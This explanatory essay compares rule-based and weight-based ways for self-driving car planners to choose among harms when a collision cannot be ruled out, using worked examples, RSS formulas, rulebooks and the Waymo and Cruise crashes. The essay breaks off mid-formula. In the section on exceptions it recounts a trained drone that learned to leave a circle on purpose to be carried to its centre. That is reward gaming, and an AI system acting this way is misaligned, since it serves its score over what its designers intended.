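# Rules or weights: how a self-driving car should decide when a collision cannot be ruled out

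## What the car has to decide

A self-driving car uses sensors to observe the road and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). On nearly all such miles, the car can obey the traffic rules without hurting anyone, but occasionally every available manoeuvre risks hitting someone or something. A human driver would just react, and other people would judge the reaction afterwards, but the software's reaction depends on choices its developers made long before. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about what form those choices should take.

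A car is on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which drivers in the United States may not normally cross, when something runs into its lane. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit it, or swerve over the line and risk a head-on collision. Lemley and Casey, two legal scholars at Stanford, discuss this case in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), and their answer depends on what is in the lane. They would accept a higher risk of a head-on crash to avoid a child. For a squirrel, they think the car should cross only if that risk seems low, and for a dog they say only "maybe".

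The road, the speed and the brakes are the same in all three versions. What changes is how bad it would be to hit the thing in the lane, and no camera can measure that. (The oncoming car may have a child in it too.)

### From sensors to steering

The planner is the part of the driving software that compares possible paths many times a second and picks one. It depends on several earlier steps.

The software first has to detect that something is there. Waymo's cars combine cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and radar, which tracks speed and works in rain and fog. The software then classifies what it has detected by assigning probabilities. If a parked van hides half of the object, it might assign 60 per cent to a dog, 30 per cent to a child and 10 per cent to a blowing bag. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for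 Autonomous Vehicles*, print a photograph of a street next to a laser scanner's view of it, which shows much less detail. They warned that classification was never fully accurate and could miss a person's posture or which way they were facing. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since 2016, but the planning software still works from estimates.

Next, the software predicts where everything will be over the coming seconds. The dog may keep running or turn back, and the oncoming driver may brake.

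The planner sets out candidate paths based on these predictions. Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford, simulated a scene very close to the one above, with an obstacle blocking the car's lane. Their car had three options: brake to a stop, pass on the left across the centre line, or pass on the right along the shoulder. The planner scores each path, picks the best one and starts to follow it. A fraction of a second later, it repeats the process with fresh data. The car can therefore begin to brake while the shape is still ambiguous and change course once it is plainly a child.

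Neural networks now do most of this work at Waymo, in much the same order. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines the sensor data to identify objects and their properties, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Separate software then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

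### How a planner scores a path

The planner scores each possible path with a formula called a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton begin with a harmless example that adds up how far the car strays from its intended line and how abruptly the steering changes, each multiplied by a number that the engineer picks. A large number on steering makes the ride smooth but lets the car wander a little, while a small one keeps the car close to the line even if it has to jerk the wheel.

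Harm can go into the same sum. An outcome weight is a number stating how bad one result, such as hitting a dog, is relative to others. The expected harm of a manoeuvre is the probability of each harmful result times its weight, added up:

$$H(m) = \sum_i p_i(m)\, w_i$$

Here *m* is the manoeuvre, *p*ᵢ(*m*) is the probability that it leads to result *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that result. Suppose braking leaves a probability *p* of hitting the thing in the lane, and swerving brings a probability *q* of a head-on crash. If nothing else matters, swerving has the lower expected harm when *q* times the weight of a head-on crash is less than *p* times the weight of hitting the thing. If the thing is a squirrel instead of the child, the second product is almost zero, so braking in the lane has the lower expected harm even when *q* is tiny.

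The formula can also account for uncertainty about what the object is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it is a child and a 60 per cent chance that it is a dog, 30 per cent of the weight assigned to a child may easily exceed 60 per cent of the weight assigned to a dog. The car might therefore swerve as it would for a child, even when the object is probably a dog.

Some requirements don't suit this kind of trade-off. Gerdes and Thornton argue that it makes little sense to treat a collision with a pedestrian as a million times worse than a sharp turn of the steering wheel, partly because such lopsided numbers can make the controller behave erratically. They would instead use a constraint, a condition a path must meet however well it scores otherwise. Constraints can include staying inside a solid line and not hitting anyone.

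Sometimes no path meets all the constraints. Engineers then use a soft constraint, which the car may break at a very high penalty when no path satisfies it. When Gerdes and Thornton made both edges of the lane strict constraints in the simulation, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, blocking the road. With softer constraints, it could pass on the left where the road allowed passing and nothing was coming, or otherwise along the shoulder if that was safe.

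### Where human judgement comes in

The judgement is easy to find in a hand-written planner because an engineer typed it in. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort and an automated ambulance might keep a greater distance from pedestrians.

A learned planner has no written rule for what to do about a dog. It practises, largely in simulation, and learns to drive in ways that raise its score on a reward function defined by its designers. Outcome weights take the form of rewards and penalties in that function. Waymo trains its driver this way but gives no figures in its posts. Academic researchers publish theirs, for drivers that exist only in simulation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) awards 1 point for reaching the destination and deducts 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road, so a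 driver that has one collision and still arrives scores 0.25. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two drivers built on the same network. Both earn 2.0 for arriving, but the collision coefficient is 0.5 for one and 3.0 for the other.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, make the collision penalty grow with speed, so that the penalty for a crash at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) is three times the penalty for one at a standstill. They also set the size of the penalty at random for each simulated driver, so that the road has different kinds of drivers. In all these cases, people decided how much a crash matters compared with getting somewhere. None of the three papers sets different penalties for hitting a child and hitting a dog.

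*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) makes the moral choice explicit. It uses a "selfish" mode as a baseline for an "ethical" mode, which counts the risk to every road user nearby. The ethical mode has separate weights for the average risk, how unequally the risk falls, and the risk to the person worst off. Designers still have to choose the size of each weight.

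Human judgments also enter Waymo's system in other places. A second AI system, the Critic, looks for undesirable driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, so someone has had to decide what counts as undesirable. Human experts also help decide when a new version is fit for the road. An outsider who wanted to know how the company ranks hitting a dog against a head-on collision couldn't find the answer in one line of code, because it would be spread across the rewards, the Critic, the checking layer and the release decision.

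### Unavoidable harms and chosen ones

Lemley and Casey distinguish two kinds of harm that even a car in perfect working order will cause. Unavoidable harms happen when a person or object appears with too little time or distance left for even better software to prevent a collision. Deliberate least-cost harms, where "cost" means more than money, happen when the car has enough warning to affect the outcome but cannot avoid harm entirely. Its developers must therefore have decided in advance which outcome is least bad. The child, the dog and the squirrel belong to this second group whenever the car still has time to swerve.

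The best-known example of such a choice is the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Journalists and academics have written much about self-driving cars in similar situations. Lemley and Casey think such cases, like a choice between hitting a child and hitting two elderly people, will be rare. But a car will have to choose "thousands of times a day" where to change lanes, how closely to follow the car in front and when to accelerate on a slip road. Each of these choices has a small probability of injuring someone.

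One example is how much room a car leaves between a cyclist on one side and cars on the other. Moving half a metre away from the cyclist makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but it can add up over a whole fleet. A habit that adds one injury every ten million miles would cause about twenty injuries over the 200 million miles Waymo has driven.

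Engineers have begun to treat this as a separate design problem. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner meant to spread risk fairly among road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that recent planners calculate risk only from the car's point of view, and finds that the risk generally differs when assessed from the position of other people on the road. A planner that keeps the car's risk low may therefore not keep other people's risk low.

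A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how the small choices lead into the dramatic ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A 9-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and hurried across the street between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck her. She reported minor injuries. The car could hardly have swerved into the opposite lane, where a queue of vehicles had stopped. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact at under 6 mph.

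The car could have been going slower before she appeared, even though the harm looks unavoidable from that moment on. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 253, which is the square of just under 16. By this rough estimate, a car going 15 mph that braked equally hard would have stopped before it reached her. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

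The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, took up the same point when it opened an investigation. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The question concerns how the car drives on every school morning. It also makes Lemley and Casey's line between the two kinds of harm less firm than it first appears, since which kind a harm counts as depends largely on how many seconds before the impact one starts to look.

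### What the law can do, and four answers

When a car injures someone, a court can award damages, which are money paid to the victim to make up for the loss. It can also issue an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties for disobedience. Deterrence means discouraging harmful conduct by attaching a penalty or payment to it. Cost internalisation, a related idea, means making whoever causes a harm bear its cost, so that they consider it when they make choices. Lemley and Casey see a parallel in the car's software, where a flat prohibition works like an injunction and a weight works like a price.

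There are four main answers to how to specify the car's choice. The first is to write rules, with their exceptions, that state when the car may cross the line and when it must stay in its lane. The second is to give each outcome a weight and let the planner choose the manoeuvre with the least expected harm. The third is to require the car to brake in its lane and involve no one else, and some who favour this add that a well-designed car never meets a real dilemma. The fourth is to make the manufacturer pay for the harm its cars do and leave the engineering to it, though it still has to program the car to do something when the child runs out.

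## Written rules and their exceptions

A rule for the car on the two-lane road could be as short as "never cross a double yellow line". Buyers, police officers and oncoming drivers can all know it in advance. Engineers can give it to the planner as a constraint, run the software on a million simulated roads and count the crossings. The rule applies to every car, and a passenger who is late for a flight can't override it.

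Lemley and Casey favour weights, but they grant that rules in code have an advantage over rules for people. A person can ignore an injunction, and a large company can fail to comply even when the penalties are severe. But once a programmer has translated an order such as "do not exceed the speed limit" into code, the car will comply.

Written rules could also allow a mathematical proof of safety, which test driving can't supply. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, estimates how far a car would have to drive to prove its safety by statistics alone. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the three researchers guessed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. At an average of 30 mph, testing for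 one fatal accident in a billion hours takes about 30 billion miles, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever engineers change the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1 per cent of that, though well past the 30 million or so that the same arithmetic requires to match human drivers. A mathematical proof doesn't need the miles, because it covers every situation that meets its assumptions.

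### A rule with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors base their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. RSS uses equations to define "reasonable", which courts decide case by case. It builds on five familiar driving rules: leave room for the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, slow down where you can't see, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

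The first maxim becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f the speed of the front car. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ, before it starts to brake. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at rate *a* during that time. The third is the distance it then needs to stop from the speed it has reached, braking at a rate of at least *b*ₘᵢₙ. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking to a halt at *b*ₘₐₓ, the hardest rate that can reasonably be expected. The subscript plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

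Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 5 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 44.1 metres. Subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, means the rear car must stay about 29 metres behind.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS forbids the rear car from accelerating faster than *a* during the response time, then requires it to brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In the proof, the rear car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, the prescribed braking restores it or stops the car before contact. The rear car therefore never hits the front one, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*ₘₐₓ. Shalev-Shwartz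 and colleagues extend the method to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and argue that if everyone on the road complied, there would be no collisions.

Other researchers have since checked and extended parts of RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the following-distance rule prevents collisions, and carries the proof over to code that runs in a simulator. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, because the original equations gave no way to derive what the rules jointly imply. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) values RSS because it breaks the vague goal of safety into concrete, checkable conditions. Those conditions don't depend on how the driving software works inside, so engineers can apply them to a path that a neural network proposes.

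The guarantee depends on the values used in the formula. If the front car might brake infinitely hard, the last term vanishes and the gap in the example grows from 29 to 54 metres. Every driver would have to treat the car ahead as already stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. With a low *b*ₘₐₓ, traffic flows well, but a car ahead will occasionally brake harder than the formula allows for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators choose the values, with different ones for ice and for a machine's quicker reactions. Even a rule this clear therefore involves a trade-off between safety and traffic flow, but regulators would make it once, in advance, and everyone could see the result.

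Under RSS, the car must brake for the child in the lane, and must also swerve if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. If an oncoming car is too close by the formula, the car may not swerve, even when the oncoming driver could very probably brake harder than the formula assumes. How bad it would be to hit the child does not affect the decision. RSS also sets who has priority on each type of road. On a fast road with a pavement, a car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, and if someone steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A court can use this rule to decide whom to blame, but it is less useful to someone who wants the planner to choose the lesser harm.

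### The exceptions nobody writes down

Lemley and Casey's objection to rules starts from how people read them. Drivers and police officers take "don't cross the double yellow line" to mean "don't cross it unless you have to swerve around a child". The speed limit has an unwritten exception for rushing to the emergency room. If a court forbids a landowner to cut timber, no judge will punish the owner for felling a rotten tree that is about to land on the neighbour's house. Legislators and judges can write short rules because the people who read them will supply the exceptions.

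Code contains only the exceptions that someone writes into it, and Lemley and Casey call it "hard" to tell a car exactly when to swerve. They start with an exception for a child, but the car should presumably swerve for adults too, and perhaps for dogs and deer. Each exception also needs its own limit on how much risk from oncoming traffic the car may accept, and that limit should be stricter for a squirrel than for a child.

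Writing exceptions into the rules quickly gets hard because the conditions multiply. With five kinds of obstacle, ten levels of risk from oncoming traffic and ten levels of confidence that braking alone will do, the drafter already has 500 cases to settle, before considering rain or a passenger without a seat belt. Anyone who settled them consistently would probably notice that a short formula could generate most of the answers. This is roughly why Lemley and Casey find it "more plausible" to give each outcome a weight.

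They wrote in 2019 that machines lack common sense, but that claim is now dated. A large language model can list most of these exceptions when asked, so a developer could in principle give the car the short rule and let a model interpret it. But the rule would then lose much of its appeal, because nobody could predict from it when the car will cross the line, and no theorem prover could confirm that it won't.

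A drafter must also consider how a machine might carry out an instruction. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that leaving the circle was a quick way to reach the middle, which its instructions rewarded, so it began to fly out on purpose. Lemley and Casey doubt that judges, who are not programmers, would foresee such behaviour when drafting an order, and they expect programmers to make mistakes when translating the order into code. If the car's behaviour comes from training, there may be no line of code to change.

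Lemley and Casey's strongest example is the seemingly indisputable order never to hit a pedestrian. In the expected-harm formula, this order gives hitting a pedestrian infinite weight. Every trip along a street with pavements carries some tiny chance of hitting someone, so its expected harm is also infinite. A car following the order might avoid surface streets and join a jam on the freeway, however long the delay. It might also run into another car to remove a small risk to someone on foot. Taken literally, the order gives the planner no way to choose between a quiet street and a busy one, since the expected harm is infinite on both. Lemley and Casey would accept an infinite weight if nothing of value had to be weighed against it, but they think that is rarely so.

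Instead of setting a rule, such as a 25 mph limit, a court could order the car to take reasonable care around pedestrians, which lawyers would call a standard. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard states an aim and leaves a judge or jury to decide afterwards whether someone met it. Most of tort law, the law of accidental injury and other civil wrongs, consists of standards. Lemley and Casey think there is good reason for this, because the court can wait until it knows what happened.

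The planner's developers must decide what reasonable care requires before the child runs out. They therefore have to make a standard addressed to a car company more exact when they write it into the software. One way is RSS, which translates "reasonable care" into a response time and three rates of acceleration and braking. Another is to use a set of outcome weights.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

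Engineers can use both rules and weights in the same planner. Gerdes and Thornton compare two tools engineers already have, constraints and cost functions, to two traditions in ethics. A constraint resembles a duty in deontological ethics, which requires or forbids some acts regardless of their results. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that neither tool is enough alone and ask which parts of driving suit each one.

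Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding collisions a constraint and treat most traffic law as a cost, even though governments have written it as rules. They base this on how people drive. Motorists roll through four-way stops, and Google's early self-driving cars got stuck at such junctions because they waited for everyone else to halt. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and use the shoulder to pass someone waiting to turn left. Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a robot built to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling", but they expect the public would also dislike one that holds up traffic.

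In their blocked-lane simulations, the engineers can write an exception to the double-line rule as a number, because they set the penalty for crossing the centre line separately for each stretch of road. They make the penalty low in a passing zone and keep it high where the car can't see far enough ahead, however much of a hurry the passenger is in.

For collisions, Gerdes and Thornton propose a short hierarchy modelled on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to obey the first law, and it should not hit anything else unless one of the first two laws requires it. Traffic law could come fourth. The car only has to classify what is in front of it, not predict injuries. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse result, for instance when a minor injury to a pedestrian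 would have cost society less than heavy property damage. They think people might tolerate that in return for clear priorities.

How Gerdes and Thornton would put the hierarchy into code matters more for the argument than its wording. They use soft constraints, with a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a car. The more rules the engineers add, the more often no path satisfies them all and the planner has to choose by comparing penalties. So a planner built this way follows duties on an ordinary day but compares weights when a collision can't be ruled out. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge this and call the result a hybrid.

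### Ranking the rules

Another engineering reply is meant to avoid such numbers, at least between rules of different importance. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

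The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority. If every rule is ranked, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and chooses the one that violates it less. It moves to the next rule only if the paths tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by first letter and then by second. A rulebook may also leave some pairs of rules unranked, and each manufacturer can then decide how to rank them.

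This resolves the double-line case. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so a car that can't stop in time crosses if the other lane is empty. Censi and his co-authors also split the collision rule in two, ranking the rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault above the rule against collisions that someone else causes. When an oncoming vehicle fills the other lane, the car therefore stays in its lane and hits what is there.

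The researchers tested both versions on the planner of a research car. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and they limited its braking so that it needed nearly 13 metres to stop, more than the gap even if the other vehicles had been stationary. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to brake and lowered the impact speed. When at-fault collisions ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

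Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rules as minor as "do not scare farm animals". This answers much of Lemley and Casey's complaint about endless exceptions. Two hundred rules can conflict in 19,900 pairs, but the order of priority determines which rule takes precedence, so nobody has to write an exception for each pair.

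The ranking does not remove all the weights, because some of them are now in the scores. If the score for harming people is kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed, then hitting four people at 10 mph counts about the same as hitting one person at 20 mph, though a doctor might judge those outcomes differently. The score also makes no distinction between a child and an adult of the same size. Whoever chooses kinetic energy as the score is deciding how bad each of these outcomes is relative to the others.

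Weights also appear within each rank, because Censi and his co-authors allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. With 200 rules in a dozen groups, each group holds about 17 on average. In one of their experiments, the car had to change lanes near a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. Its path depended on a single constant that set how much a sharp turn mattered compared with a late lane change.

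The ranking has no weights between ranks, so small probabilities cause trouble. The formal definition compares outcomes as if the planner knew them, but a planner has only probabilities. The natural fix is to compare expected violations, and the experiment with the two vehicles already uses an expected collision speed. Under a strict ranking, however, the slightest increase in the expected violation of a higher rule overrides all the rules below it.

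Suppose the child runs out too late for the car to stop, on a road where cars have priority. By the logic of RSS, hitting the child would not be the car's fault, but a head-on crash on the wrong side of the line would be. If avoiding at-fault collisions strictly comes first, even a one-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash is enough to keep the car in its lane, where it will almost certainly hit the child. If engineers instead strictly enforce Gerdes and Thornton's hierarchy, which puts pedestrians first, the car would accept a near-certain head-on crash to reduce the risk to the child by one in a million. Hardly anyone would defend either choice. Strictly ranking one harm above another amounts to giving it infinitely more weight, so it has the same problem as the order never to hit a pedestrian.

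The usual solution is to set a threshold. The planner could treat any probability below one in ten thousand as zero, declare a tie on the top rule and move to the next one. This works, and something like it is probably unavoidable, since otherwise no car could drive at all. But whoever picks the threshold decides how much risk to a child the car may ignore for the sake of a lower rule. A slight increase in a risk can also take it from being ignored to overriding every lower rule, and the ignored risks still add up across a fleet.

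So ranking avoids weights when the planner is nearly certain what each path will lead to, as with an empty lane and a painted line. When the outcomes are uncertain, ranking mostly leaves the weights implicit. It may still be worth having for political reasons. Censi and colleagues don't think engineers should choose the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave them to national or global regulation after a public debate. A parliament would probably find it easier to debate whether pedestrians come before property than whether the ratio between their weights should be 400 or 500.

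### A fixed response that misfired

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. These facts appear in a report that the two companies commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and that Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

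The car moved off because its software was designed to pull over out of traffic by default after certain collisions. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars on a busy street. Cruise later told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

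The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

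This is very close to what Lemley and Casey warned of. A person who learns to pull over after a collision doesn't need a separate instruction to check whether anyone is under the car. Cruise recalled the software, and NHTSA listed up to 950 units as affected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the defect as a pullover "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", a description that doesn't specify when a pullover is undesired.

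The car's behavior before the impact, however, supports a firm rule. The woman had first walked through the Cruise car's own lane, and during the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A machine-learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take all due care and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with that law. If engineers had made the law a firm constraint, the car would have been moving more slowly or been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane. Exponent found that the car could still have avoided her completely by braking the moment she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but it sent the command to brake about half a second too late.

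NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were "exercising appropriate caution" around pedestrians, and later used almost the same words about Waymo. It judged both companies by a general standard of caution.

Outcome weights would not have kept the car still if the software put the chance of a person underneath at zero, since zero times any weight is zero. But the software had little basis for that estimate, because it had classified her as a pedestrian, on and off, until 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. A planner that kept even a small probability that she was under the car, and weighed it against the disruption of blocking a lane for a few minutes, would have waited. Koopman instead proposes a rule that after a crash like this, the car should not move again until remote staff have cleared it. That rule would have worked here, but he proposed it only after this crash had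 shown the need for it.

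## Weights on outcomes

Supporters of weights want the car to handle cases that no rule-writer imagined. If every outcome has a number, the planner can compare any two manoeuvres, even in those cases. A planner needs figures, but Lemley and Casey offer only a rough order: killing a squirrel is bad, a head-on collision is much worse, and killing a child is "(Probably? Maybe?)" worse still.

### The two-lane road in numbers

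The following figures are invented for illustration. Hitting a squirrel has a weight of 1, hitting a dog 50, a head-on crash 10,000 and hitting a child 20,000. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 0.6 probability of hitting whatever is there. If it swerves over the double yellow line, that probability falls to 0.05, but the car now has a 0.02 probability of a head-on crash.

For the child, braking has an expected harm of 0.6 × 20,000, or 12,000. Swerving has an expected harm of 0.05 × 20,000 plus 0.02 × 10,000, or 1,200, so the car swerves. For the dog, the expected harm is 30 from braking and 202.5 from swerving. For the squirrel, it is 0.6 from braking and 200.05 from swerving. The car brakes for both animals because the risk of a head-on crash adds 200 to the expected harm of swerving, whatever is in the lane.

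In the same calculation, swerving lowers the probability of hitting the obstacle by 0.55 but adds 200 to the weighted total, so it is the better choice only if the obstacle's weight is above 200 ÷ 0.55, or about 364. A deer or a fallen mattress needs its own weight but not its own set of rules. The drafter who faced 500 cases now has to choose six weights, one for each of the five kinds of obstacle and one for the head-on crash. The levels of risk enter the formula as probabilities.

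The answer also changes with the traffic. Suppose the car can see a long stretch of empty road, and the probability of a head-on crash is 0.0001. The turning point drops to a weight of about 1.8, so the car swerves for the dog but still brakes for the squirrel. It would swerve for the dog if that probability were below about 1 in 360, and for the squirrel only if it were below about 1 in 18,000. A rule-writer would have to set those two limits separately.

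Engineers can add another manoeuvre just as easily. Suppose the car can also brake while moving to the edge of its own lane, which leaves a 0.4 probability of hitting the thing and a 0.0005 probability of a head-on crash. The expected harms are then:

| In the lane | Brake in lane | Brake at edge of lane | Swerve over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.6 | 5.4 | 200.05 |
| Dog | 30 | 25 | 202.5 |
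| Child | 12,000 | 8,005 | 1,200 |

With these weights, the car brakes for the squirrel, moves over for the dog and swerves for the child, without needing a rule about moving over for dogs.

Weights also let the car decide what to do when it can't identify the object. With the original probabilities, if the object is either a child or a squirrel, a 1.8 per cent chance that it is a child is enough to make the car swerve, since 1.8 per cent of 20,000 is about 360. A rule about children would need its own cut-off for how sure the car must be that the object is a child. If the drafter set it at 50 per cent, the car would brake in its lane even when there was a 40 per cent chance that the object was a child.

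Because of this sensitivity, a classifier that gave every passing squirrel a 2 per cent chance of being a child would send the car over the line each time. Small errors in a weight do little damage, because they change the choice only when the two manoeuvres are almost equally bad. If an animal should have a weight of 350 and an engineer enters 380, the car wrongly swerves, but this raises the expected harm only from 210 to 217.5. Errors in small probabilities can do much more damage, because the formula multiplies them by large weights. If the car swerves for the dog because it puts the chance of a head-on crash at 0.0001, and the true figure is 0.01, the expected harm is 102.5, compared with 30 for braking.

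The weights can also have unintended consequences. With a child at 20,000 and a head-on crash at 10,000, the car would swerve for the child even if a head-on crash were certain, because the total for swerving would be 11,000, still less than the 12,000 for not swerving. Few people would want that, because a head-on crash can kill several people, perhaps including a child. The weight for a head-on crash is probably too low, or it should depend on the speed and on how many people are at risk. But anyone who has the numbers can find this fault with simple arithmetic before the car goes on the road.

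### The price of a missed turn

Two inventors at Google, where Waymo began, used similar numbers in a patent. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) describes a car waiting behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see the light better. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, and the move would raise the probability of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, so the expected gain is 30 points.

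Against this, the car adds up the bad events that the move might cause. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, a collision from behind 10,000 and one with the truck 5,000. The inventors multiply each magnitude by its probability, such as 0.001 per cent for the pedestrian, and the four crash risks come to 6.5 points. Losing part of the sensors' current view adds 1.5, for a total of 8. The score is therefore 22, above the threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes.

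However, if the car had planned to turn right at the light, the move would force it to find another route. Rerouting has a magnitude of 50 and is certain, so the total rises to 58 and the car stays behind the truck. The missed turn counts for almost eight times as much as all the crash risks together.

By these figures, hitting one pedestrian is as bad as missing 2,000 turns. If each missed turn adds five minutes to a trip, that is about a week of one passenger's time, so the weight of 100,000 is smaller than it looks. Teller and Lombrozo present the numbers only as an illustration, and the manoeuvre is not an emergency. Their patent also shows how much one sum can include, from the annoyance of passengers and other drivers to the computing time that the calculation takes.

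### Estimating the injury

A fixed weight for hitting a child makes a collision at 5 mph count as much as one at 40 mph. Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, instead estimate how badly each person would be hurt. Their planner calculates the risk to every road user on each possible path, and sets aside paths that are too risky before it compares the scores of the rest.

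Risk here is again the probability of a collision times the harm. A neural network predicts where a road user will be at every tenth of a second ahead, using up to two seconds of their past movement, the movement of others nearby and an image of the road layout. Each prediction is a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that spread that overlaps the space the car would occupy. This estimate accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for errors in the sensors or in the car's own steering.

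For the harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's velocity:

$$\Delta v_A = s\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad s = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2 v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

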